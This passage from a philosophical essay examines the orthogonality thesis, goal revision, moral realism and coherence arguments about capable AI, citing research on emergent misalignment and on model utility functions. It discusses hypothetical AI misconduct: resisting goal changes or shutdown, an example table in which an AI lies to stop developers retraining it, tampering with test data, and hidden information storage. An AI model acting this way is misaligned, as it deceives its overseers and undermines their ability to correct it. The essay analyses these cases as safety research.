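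The orthogonality thesis is not true by definition, even if intelligence is just skill with means. Under that definition, a foolish end cannot by itself make an agent unintelligent, but an intelligent agent with a foolish end might still be impossible. Similarly, if we define a good cook as someone who can make whatever dish she wants to make, it does not follow that a good cook could be indifferent to how food tastes, because people might learn to cook well only by caring about taste. Dung thinks a successful objection to the thesis would have to take this form, showing that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

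Yudkowsky describes another way for the thesis to fail. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake might need a defect in its self-reflection to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect might limit its intelligence. He says he means the thesis to be true in practice, not by definition.

The orthogonality thesis is trivial for some designs. Armstrong points out that if programmers wrote a machine's utility function explicitly, they can replace it and leave the planning code alone. The thesis also becomes trivial if we attribute goals too freely. His earlier draft observes that any agent that makes finitely many decisions can be described as maximising some utility function. By that standard, a robot whose goal was to take exactly the route it took would be a perfect planner. The thesis has more content when it concerns learned systems and we require evidence of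 their goals, because nobody can replace one part of a trained network and be sure that its skills will stay the same.

### Whether every goal is equally easy

Yudkowsky also states a strong form of the thesis, which says that the only difficulty an agent faces in pursuing a goal is working out how to achieve it. He imagines aliens who pay the equivalent of a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to reason about them just as well. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that supplements Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, gives a similar argument about a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. Boredom with the cubes will not make this person stop, and it would not stop a mind whose actions depended only on which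 option produces the most cubes.

The two cases are not quite parallel, because the cube seller works to feed their family, while the machine has no further reason for what it does. The example therefore does not show what would happen if the machine reflected on its final goal. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form of the thesis would be false if paperclips were harder to keep as a goal than kindness. He expects a paperclip maximiser to refuse any change that would lead to fewer paperclips, but that depends on whether it judges future outcomes by its present goal, as with the delivery robot.

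*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but denies that we should expect training and competition to produce one. As the machine's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and rivals that pursued intelligence itself would not have this extra work. This does not refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, because someone the aliens paid to make paperclips would have to do the same work. But the extra work might affect which machines win, if several are competing and none has already taken control.

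None of this shows that all goals are equally easy to build into a machine, and the thesis's defenders do not claim that they are. Bostrom says his thesis does not imply that it is easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. He expects simple goals to be easier to instil. For example, he thinks a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. The If Anyone Builds It supplement says that any method of growing AIs makes some preferences easier to instil than others. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast with Bostrom, expect gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers in training, to favour complex, weird and unintended preferences.

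The best case for equal ease comes from reinforcement learning. Dung notes that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. But a system learns little if rewards are too rare, and Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could produce the general abilities of a superintelligence. He also treats the reward function as fixing the final goal, though a learned system may end up with a different goal, as did the agent that collected keys and ignored chests.

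Experiments on language models suggest that goals, or at least patterns of behaviour, come in bundles. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on one narrow task begins to behave badly on many unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but did not find strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also predict a model's later alignment scores from its internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training. If every combination of behaviours were equally easy to produce, this earlier activity should not have predicted the scores.

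The effect may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because their answers differed in length from those in the bad examples. After matching the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned again. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why narrow training has such broad effects. These experiments also measure the models' answers to questions, which are indirect evidence of final goals.

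The claim that intelligence is equally easy to combine with any goal would need a strong predictive default. A given method of building machines would have to produce skill with means just as readily whatever the end. The constitutive default is too weak to support this, since a robot that drives towards its destination 60 per cent of the time already counts as having a goal. The justificatory default is irrelevant, because whether norms on ends need a defence does not affect how much computing power it takes to train a machine.

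### Whether goals are independent of intelligence in trained systems

Statistical independence is the least plausible of the three claims. The data and rewards that developers use to make models capable also shape whatever goals the models have. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn both from text that people wrote. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

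This is a good reason to expect capable language models to share some values, but it does not show that other pairings are impossible. Heylighen also argues that they are impossible, because an intelligence without values to tell it what is relevant would face far more possibilities than any computer could evaluate. But chess programs plan without evaluating every possibility, and the country that filled a valley with paperclips could do the same.

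*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some statistical evidence. It asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. More capable models had more similar utility functions. Larger models also tended to disfavour outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. The researchers suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models with a different method and found similar patterns. Most models prioritised benevolence, security and self-direction, and GPT models that reason step by step scored higher on benevolence than other GPT models.

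A fitted utility function may not describe anything as stable as a final goal. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven versions. A model that prefers a partial cure for a disease to some alternative should also prefer a complete cure to that alternative. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome rose or held steady at every step up the ladder.

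| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made each model more consistent, but the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Even so, the results weaken the inference from similar utility functions to similar goals. They do not make independence more likely, because they are no evidence that a model's goals are unrelated to the training that made it capable.

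The predictive default is not enough to show that a system's capability and its final goals are independent. Even if we could expect every capable system to take suitable means to its ends, its capability might still be evidence of what those ends are. But arguments for caution do not need independence. Tarsney takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that skill at reasoning about means does not guarantee any particular final goal. He argues that if many goals would also lead an agent to seek power, we should not be extremely confident before deploying a very capable agent that it won't seek power.

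A correlation between intelligence and goals is not always reassuring, either. In the *Utility Engineering* experiments, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If models share values because they share training data, they can share bad ones, and the pattern could change when developers change the data.

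## Whether a generally intelligent agent would judge its own ends

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if "intelligence" means skill with means, as it does for Bostrom. But a superintelligent AI would be better than people at nearly everything, and one thing people do is think about whether their goals are worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that writers on AI risk rely on a narrow meaning of "intelligence" in one premise and a wide meaning in another. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

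1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and it would escape their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. They think the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Their objection has five steps:

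1. The standard argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises.
2. If it means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them.
3. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful, because a system that only finds means to a given goal would be too limited to escape human control.
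4. No other meaning is general enough for the first premise and instrumental enough for the second.
5. So the standard argument is not sound.

Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold only for that part of a superintelligence's abilities, and the other parts might still affect its goals. Similarly, a person's skill at arithmetic may have no effect on her politics even if her education as a whole does.

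### Reflection on goals and game-playing programs

Müller and Cannon support the second step by pointing to humans. If parents raised a child to care only about counting grains of sand, she could later doubt that this was worth doing. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be different has to say that it could not reflect on its goals, could but would not, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so Müller and Cannon think any of these claims would need substantial new arguments.

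Their evidence for the third step comes from game-playing programs. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are superhuman at their games but do not threaten humanity. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. Omohundro has imagined a more dangerous chess computer, which infers that it could play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. To reach this conclusion, it has to consider things other than chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside a frame, and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing against a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

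Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that an agent can look beyond its game to work out how to win, but can't ask whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. In the standard picture, it can realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But it apparently can't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

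A less arbitrary line would separate considerations that affect whether an agent achieves its goal from those that don't. When someone closes a road, a delivery robot starts to consider side streets because they affect whether the parcel arrives. It could go on to consider the weather and the city's plans for roadworks for the same reason. But whether the parcel is worth delivering makes no difference to whether it arrives. The chess computer considers electricity for the same kind of reason that the robot considers side streets. In another of Müller and Cannon's examples, a general withdraws from a battle in order to win the war. She is much more flexible than a foot soldier who just follows orders, but she too considers only what affects her goal, and never asks whether the war is worth winning.

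A machine can therefore greatly widen its frame without questioning its final goal. This doesn't show that it never would, and a machine that understood people well would almost certainly notice that they question theirs.

### Being able to revise a goal and having a motive to

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. He leaves open how often it would do so, but expects it to revise those goals rarely or never outside special situations. If something prompted a paperclip-maximising AI to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need a standard for "better". Its goal would still be to make paperclips, so it would compare the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to,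 and would usually find that its current goal leads to more.

This AI evaluates future outcomes by its present goal, like the delivery robot that scored Tuesday's outcomes by the goal it had on Monday. Häggström is right about machines that work this way, but he does not show that every superintelligence would.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip-making machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not simply making paperclips. This answer makes his prediction that the machine will keep its final goal harder to refute, but much less informative. If any change of final goal proves that the machine had a different one all along, the prediction doesn't tell us whether it will go on making paperclips.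 Häggström later admitted that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser would then rewrite its goal, because that leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, treat such cases as counterexamples to the strong thesis that any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. The cases don't refute the weaker thesis that each pairing is possible in some environment. They also don't support Müller and Cannon, because the machine changes its goal to serve its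 old one, not because it concludes that the old one was bad.

Dung also grants Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence might even give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to do what its papers recommend. Similarly, it might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

This is a better answer to the puzzle about the improved AlphaGo than one Häggström gives. He says that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing all humans does not have negative utility if the number of wins stays the same, and that a superintelligence would be good at avoiding false beliefs. But the machine would also know what people mean when they call killing bad, and it could ask whether they are right. Häggström is more convincing when he gives "bad"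 a fixed meaning. The machine could then agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or reduce the balance of pleasure over pain, and reply that it only cares about Go.

The goals that people revise may not be their final goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. Häggström suggests that people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, and so try out different aims until one feels right. On either view, someone who gives up banking to become a nurse may not have changed a final goal. These suggestions are hard to test because nobody can inspect a person's final goals. Nobody can inspect a language model's final goals either, since nobody wrote them down. So a model might change its aims in the haphazard way Häggström describes, and neither he nor Müller and Cannon give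 a reason to expect that the changes would usually be improvements.

Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, offers a possible reason. He points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove a system's moral responsiveness without damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning. That is a good reply if Railton means only that intelligent systems would recognise moral considerations. If he means that they would also act on them, he is predicting their motives, and that prediction needs evidence from machines. One could train two systems equally hard, reward only one for treating people well, and see whether the other became worse at unrelated tasks.

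Dung also mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because scientists have human upbringings and feelings, and the Nazis persecuted many of the leading scientists of the time.

### Whether skill with means is enough for danger

The replies so far defend the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence. One can also defend the first premise for instrumental intelligence. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he thinks all intelligence is instrumental. Even skill at ethical reasoning would help a machine whose goal was to persuade people.

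The standard argument doesn't need this broad claim. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it were better than people in some strategically important areas, even if it were not a superintelligence. Planning, persuasion and hacking seem to matter more for this than insight into promises. AlphaGo is harmless because it lacks these abilities, and learning moral philosophy would not make it more dangerous. The argument also works with a weaker first premise, that superintelligent AI *might* escape human control, because its conclusion is only that there is a risk.

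Müller and Cannon accept part of this. They say highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly, but they deny that this would be a case of superintelligence escaping control. Whether the system counts as superintelligent makes little difference to someone trying to prevent the catastrophe.

Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the standard argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so that a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They complain that writers on AI risk neither state nor defend this assumption. But those writers don't need it. In explaining the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon infer that "any goal is as good as any other", which is a claim about the value of goals and not part of Bostrom's thesis.

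The other repair is to assume that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon reply that this assumption needs a defence, and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible or would be dangerous. Their question confuses lacking moral motivation with lacking all motivation. A machine with no motivation might well do nothing, but a paperclip maximiser that is indifferent to morality is still motivated to make paperclips. They are right that the assumption needs a defence, though, because some philosophers think that nobody can know what is right and be indifferent to it.

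### From moral knowledge to moral motivation

This view about motivation is one premise of the moral-realist argument against the orthogonality thesis. Häggström calls the combination of assumptions it needs the Moral Realism Tall Order. Spelled out in full, the argument is:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Anyone who knows that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
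4. In a sufficiently intelligent agent, this motivation would outweigh any other.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would do what it ought to do.

The first two steps concern what the agent believes, and the third concerns whether those beliefs motivate it. Parfit's Tuesday man shows why this is a separate step. He has no false beliefs that more information could correct, yet Parfit thought him irrational. Someone who agrees with Parfit can therefore believe in objective reasons and still expect some intelligent agents to ignore them.

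The third step is moral internalism. Dung points out that many internalists accept only a conditional version, on which a person who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she is, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet the condition. If the condition is practical rationality, we would also need to know whether skill at planning brings that kind of rationality with it, and the argument was meant to establish that it does. Many internalists also think that other motives can override moral motivation, so the fourth step does not follow from the third.

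Dung's main reply is that internalism only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgement. This creates a further difficulty, because if making such a judgement requires being moved by it, excellent reasoning may not be enough to make one. The more firmly the third step ties moral knowledge to motivation, the harder it is to show that intelligence alone would produce moral knowledge.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a recent version of the argument, that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a "genuine moral agent", the AI will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The word "genuine" obscures the step from knowing moral truths to being motivated by them. The conclusion follows if a genuine moral agent must act on the moral truths it discovers, but not if it only has to understand them. We have no reason yet to think that a superintelligence would be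 a genuine moral agent in the first sense.

Even if every step were correct, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed this morality would have strong reasons to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up almost everything else.

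Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability. Someone who thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that it would remove the danger completely, should lower her estimate of the risk by a fifth. He also describes a middle position, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection might move an AI from goal to goal until it reached one that it would keep. The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost any goal could be a stopping point, and the Tall Order suggests that only one could. If there were a few stopping points, an AI might end up with a goal that its designers did not choose and that morality does not recommend.

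### Machines that respond to reasons

Engineers could try to build machines that judge ends, instead of waiting for intelligence to produce good ones. Wright and Sparks (2023) propose this in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, as an extension of Stuart Russell's work. Russell wants to replace machines that pursue fixed objectives with machines that try to learn what people want and remain uncertain about it. Such a machine has an incentive to ask before it acts. Wright and Sparks approve, but object that what people want is not always good. They think a machine should respond to normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of an end.

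Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, develop the contrast through the example of Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and consistently prefers it to his friends and other interests. An assistant built on the economic model, which treats a rational person as someone with stable and coherent preferences, would check that Ebenezer really does prefer money and then help him get it. An assistant built on a model inspired by Aristotle would conclude that he has the wrong end, because he should pursue the right amount of money and handle it in a way that fits with the rest of a good life.

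Sherlock, by contrast, is an addict who judges that he should stop taking a drug but keeps taking it. The economic assistant has to work out what he truly prefers, and might decide that he prefers the drug, whatever he says. Even if he has a second-order preference not to want the drug, the only fault under the economic model is the conflict between his preferences, which the assistant could also resolve by helping him stop minding that he wants it. The Aristotelian assistant would follow his judgement and help him quit.

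Sherlock's case favours the Aristotelian assistant more clearly than Ebenezer's does, because Sherlock agrees with it. Sparks and Wright acknowledge the worry about paternalism and say their arguments show only that researchers should respect parts of human agency that the economic model may leave out.

Wright and Sparks say that their proposal would explain why machines should be uncertain about ends. But Russell's machine asks people what they want because people are the best source of evidence about their own wants. A machine that is uncertain about what is good has reason to ask people only if it thinks they are good judges of that. If it became confident that they were wrong, as people often have been, it would have less reason to let them switch it off.

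Wright and Sparks also say that a machine which does not do what it has good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. This is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligent", and a machine they would not call intelligent could still be very good at achieving its goals. A predictive default is what to expect unless something prevents it, so it would not count against the default if engineers built a reasons-responsive machine by careful design. To challenge the default, Wright and Sparks would have to show that ordinary methods of making machines capable also tend to make them responsive to reasons for having particular ends, or that machines without this responsiveness turn out to be poor at choosing means.

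### Practices instead of goals

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not have goals and that rational AIs should not have them either. Rational people, Grietzer says, act from practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. A practice includes actions, standards for judging them, and the dispositions and resources they draw on. In a healthy practice, actions that meet the standards tend to lead to more such actions. Grietzer cites an essay in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that good mathematics tends to produce more good mathematics. A mathematician who cares about the subject tries to help it flourish by doing mathematics well, an approach Grietzer summarizes as "promote x x-ingly".

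The slogan rules out many effective means. A scientist who cared only about spreading the truth might use propaganda, bribery and fraud, but a scientist committed to the practice of science submits her research to other scientists. An actor who wants to give great performances could first become President of the United States and then have famous directors compete for his time. If he were committed to the practice of acting, he would instead start in a regional theatre, act well, and attract better directors.

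Grietzer also gives a rough decision rule for qualities such as honesty and kindness. Let x(a) be how honest an action is, and let X be the total honesty of the agent's later actions. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a]),

where E[X | a] is the later honesty it expects if it does a. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose that f can reach 10 and g can reach only 3, and that an AI assistant has made a mistake.

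| Option | Honesty now (f) | Later honesty (g) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake fully | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Admit it a little less directly, and gain a tool for checking its claims | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie, to stop its developers from retraining it to be less honest | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An agent that cared only about its later honesty would lie. Grietzer's agent makes a small sacrifice of honesty for the tool but refuses the large one.

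Grietzer concedes that one can describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, though its utility function would look unnatural. The agent also values honesty for its own sake and takes steps to be honest later, so it has an end in the usual philosophical sense. It differs from a paperclip maximiser mainly in which means it will use. The essay therefore challenges the idea that agents have ends less than its opening suggests, and mostly challenges the expectation that they will use whatever means work.

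It can be hard to say which means belong to a practice. An AI mathematician might need to open a programming console or search for new papers, and Grietzer asks whether it would also be doing mathematics if it harvested the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries that would probably exclude this, but the matter isn't simple, because every practice needs outside support. An AI marriage therapist on Mars could be devoted to one couple and still strip the Earth of resources to serve them better. Grietzer proposes adding virtues that apply to every activity, such as kindness and honesty. The safety of the AI mathematician then depends on whether developers can train those virtues into it.

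Grietzer argues that they can, because practice-based agency is "natural", by which he means, among other things, stable, easy to learn and a feasible target for training. An appendix sets out what would have to be true for reinforcement learning to produce it:

- Rewarding kind actions, for example, has to make the system kind in situations it has not met before.
- Kind actions have to bring in enough useful resources, such as skills and reputation, to make up for passing over more general ways of gaining power.
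- The system has to be able to keep improving at every ability its developers need without becoming less kind. Ruthless engineering managers may be the most effective, but a nice one can still get better at the job without becoming less nice.
- The trained system has to help developers build a better measure of kindness for the next round of training.

These are empirical claims, and Grietzer offers reasons to find them plausible but no experiments. A reader commenting on *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, the essay's Substack version, asks why practices should be natural for machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the reader argues, the slogan becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which rules nothing out. If machines have other standards of excellence, Grietzer needs to explain why these would match human virtues. The first half of this objection is weaker than the second,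 because Grietzer's claim is about what training can produce and does not depend on machines having a nature. But a system could learn a stable practice such as pleasing its raters, in which each success led to more successes without making anyone better off.

Grietzer also allows that agents which simply maximise an outcome may be a natural kind. For his argument to count against the predictive default, he would have to show that ordinary training tends to favour practice-based agents even when developers are not aiming for them. A useful test would be to give a trained system a task it could finish faster by cheating, with no instruction against cheating and no sign that anyone was checking, and record how often it did the work properly.

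## Pressures that could make AI systems instrumentally rational

If instrumental rationality is a predictive default for AI systems, something has to cause it. Programmers can write a planner into a chess program, but nobody writes one into a learned system. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) discusses what he calls the convergent rationality thesis, the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. Being rational here means choosing actions for their consequences. If the thesis is true, developers who try to build a capable system that isn't an agent might end up with an agent anyway.

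Krueger's main example counts against the thesis. A supervised learner is a program that learns to label things from examples that people have labelled. Suppose one is learning to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and 4 in every 100 photos are too blurred to identify. It will get about half of those right by guessing, so it can't expect to score more than 98 per cent. But if every test photo showed a cat, it could score 100 per cent by always answering "cat". A program that chose its actions for their effect on its score would change the test photos if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners don't do this even when they have the opportunity. When a reader asked for an example, he cited unpublished work and a similar experiment with reinforcement learning.

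A strong version of the thesis predicts that the program would start tampering if it had enough capacity and training. Krueger suspects this version is false. He thinks imperfectly rational systems will sometimes make themselves more rational, but there may be limits they can't cross this way, just as nobody reaches infinity by repeatedly adding one.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that he couldn't tell what the thesis added. He argued that if "rational" means good at pursuing goals, people will build rational systems because people have goals. Krueger replied that an agent can pursue its goals competently while considering only a narrow range of possibilities, and that if the thesis is right, it will find ways around such limits. One reader gave a possible example from OpenAI, which had trained a simulated robot with no internal memory and believed that it sometimes stored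 information in the position of its arms. Krueger conceded that the thesis was still too vague to accept or reject. The particular causes that might produce such a trend are easier to assess.

### Exploitation

An AI purchasing agent might prefer supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay a dollar to move to a supplier it prefers. If its contract is with A, it will pay a dollar to switch to C, another to switch from C to B, and a third to switch from B to A. It then has its original contract and three dollars less, and is willing to make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. If the agent also wants to save money, its cyclic preferences lead it to act against one of its own goals.

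Arguments that capable AI systems would avoid such losses usually appeal to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries over outcomes, and it uses four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
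- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a utility u to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

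EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

Writers on AI risk have often combined this theorem with money pumps. They argue that an agent that violates the axioms will throw away things it wants, and that a very capable agent wouldn't do this, so a very capable agent must maximise expected utility. They then expect such an agent to pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, denies that any argument of this kind shows that an agent must have goals. Like Armstrong, he points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

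U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that just twitches on the floor maximises this function. The purchasing agent may similarly have wanted to visit all three suppliers and come back. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares the agent to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited this traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

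Grace nevertheless thinks that much of the original argument still holds. Shah's objection shows that an expected utility maximiser could behave in any way, but not that every way is equally likely. She also points out that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences to fit its behaviour. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that doesn't let its user attend the classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it simply wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs these differently each time it chooses, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

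Grace describes three ways AI systems could become more coherent: an agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the more coherent agent to resemble the original with fewer conflicts. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls might settle on a price of twelve. It is unlikely to stop caring about balls and start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to acquire an elaborate preference for its own twitches. It would waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

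This is a convincing but limited answer to Shah. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says that her argument doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences. The argument gives us some reason to expect a weak goal-pursuer to become a stronger one, but it doesn't explain how a system without goals would acquire them.

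The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that the pressure would make even very capable systems satisfy the axioms. Being immune to money pumps is useful only if someone is likely to try one, and a swindler can cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Coherence is also hard to achieve, because working out which action maximises expected utility is computationally intractable if the agent's picture of the world is detailed enough. Developers could instead spend the effort teaching the agent something more useful, such as how the stock market works.

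Bales points to company boards that vote by majority. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences form the same cycle as the purchasing agent's, yet companies with boards like this survive fierce competition. Bales concludes that competition and development may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them, but probably not all the way. Language models fit this weaker conclusion, since models with plainly inconsistent preferences have many users.

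Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, notes that exploitation does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Linking the two requires a separate argument that violating each axiom leads to avoidable losses, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

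Such an agent seems open to a money pump. It could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer and its own later choices.

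An agent with this policy doesn't maximise expected utility, so money pumps are a poor reason to expect that every capable system will. But the agent is still competent at taking means to its ends. It looks ahead, keeps track of what it has given up, and avoids ending up with less than it could have had. Thornley's argument therefore undermines the expected utility model of capable AI much more than the expectation that capable AI will be instrumentally rational.

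### Self-modification

An AI system that could rewrite itself or build a successor might remove some of its own faults. A reader of Krueger's post imagines an agent that reasons perfectly except that it is certain 51 is prime, whatever the evidence. The agent has no reason to build this certainty into its successor, because it expects any good reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. Without that certainty, the successor will find that 51 is 3 × 17.

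This works only if the agent doesn't test its successor on a question the agent itself gets wrong. If the agent believed that 51 was prime and asked its successor about it, it would mistake the correct answer for a defect, and might keep adjusting the successor until the successor got it wrong too.

Other faults might carry over to a successor for different reasons. Another reader describes an agent that cares only about the next hour. It would build a successor that also cares only about that hour and might still be concerned with it aeons later, in case its clock was wrong. Bales gives a similar reason to doubt that an agent with cyclical preferences would build a coherent successor. To break the purchasing agent's cycle, the successor would have to drop one of the agent's preferences, perhaps by preferring A to C. It might then pay to move from C to A, which the original agent would regard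 as paying for a worse supplier.

The case of the number 51 doesn't suggest that self-modification would also correct an agent's ends. The agent in that case can leave arithmetic to its successor because it wants the successor to have true beliefs and assumes that 51 will turn out to be prime. A paperclip maximiser that judges successors by its present goal has no similar reason to let them choose a different goal, even if, as the timing problem suggests, rationality doesn't require it to keep its present one.

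An agent's ends could still change because of threats, as in Häggström's ecosystem example, and the agent might even change them before anyone makes a threat. The reader who described the agent with the false belief also imagines a paperclip maximiser that strongly dislikes one 64-character string appearing on paper. Nobody would print the string by chance, but an enemy who knew about the dislike could threaten to print it. The paperclip maximiser might therefore build a successor without the dislike, so that nobody has a reason to make the threat.

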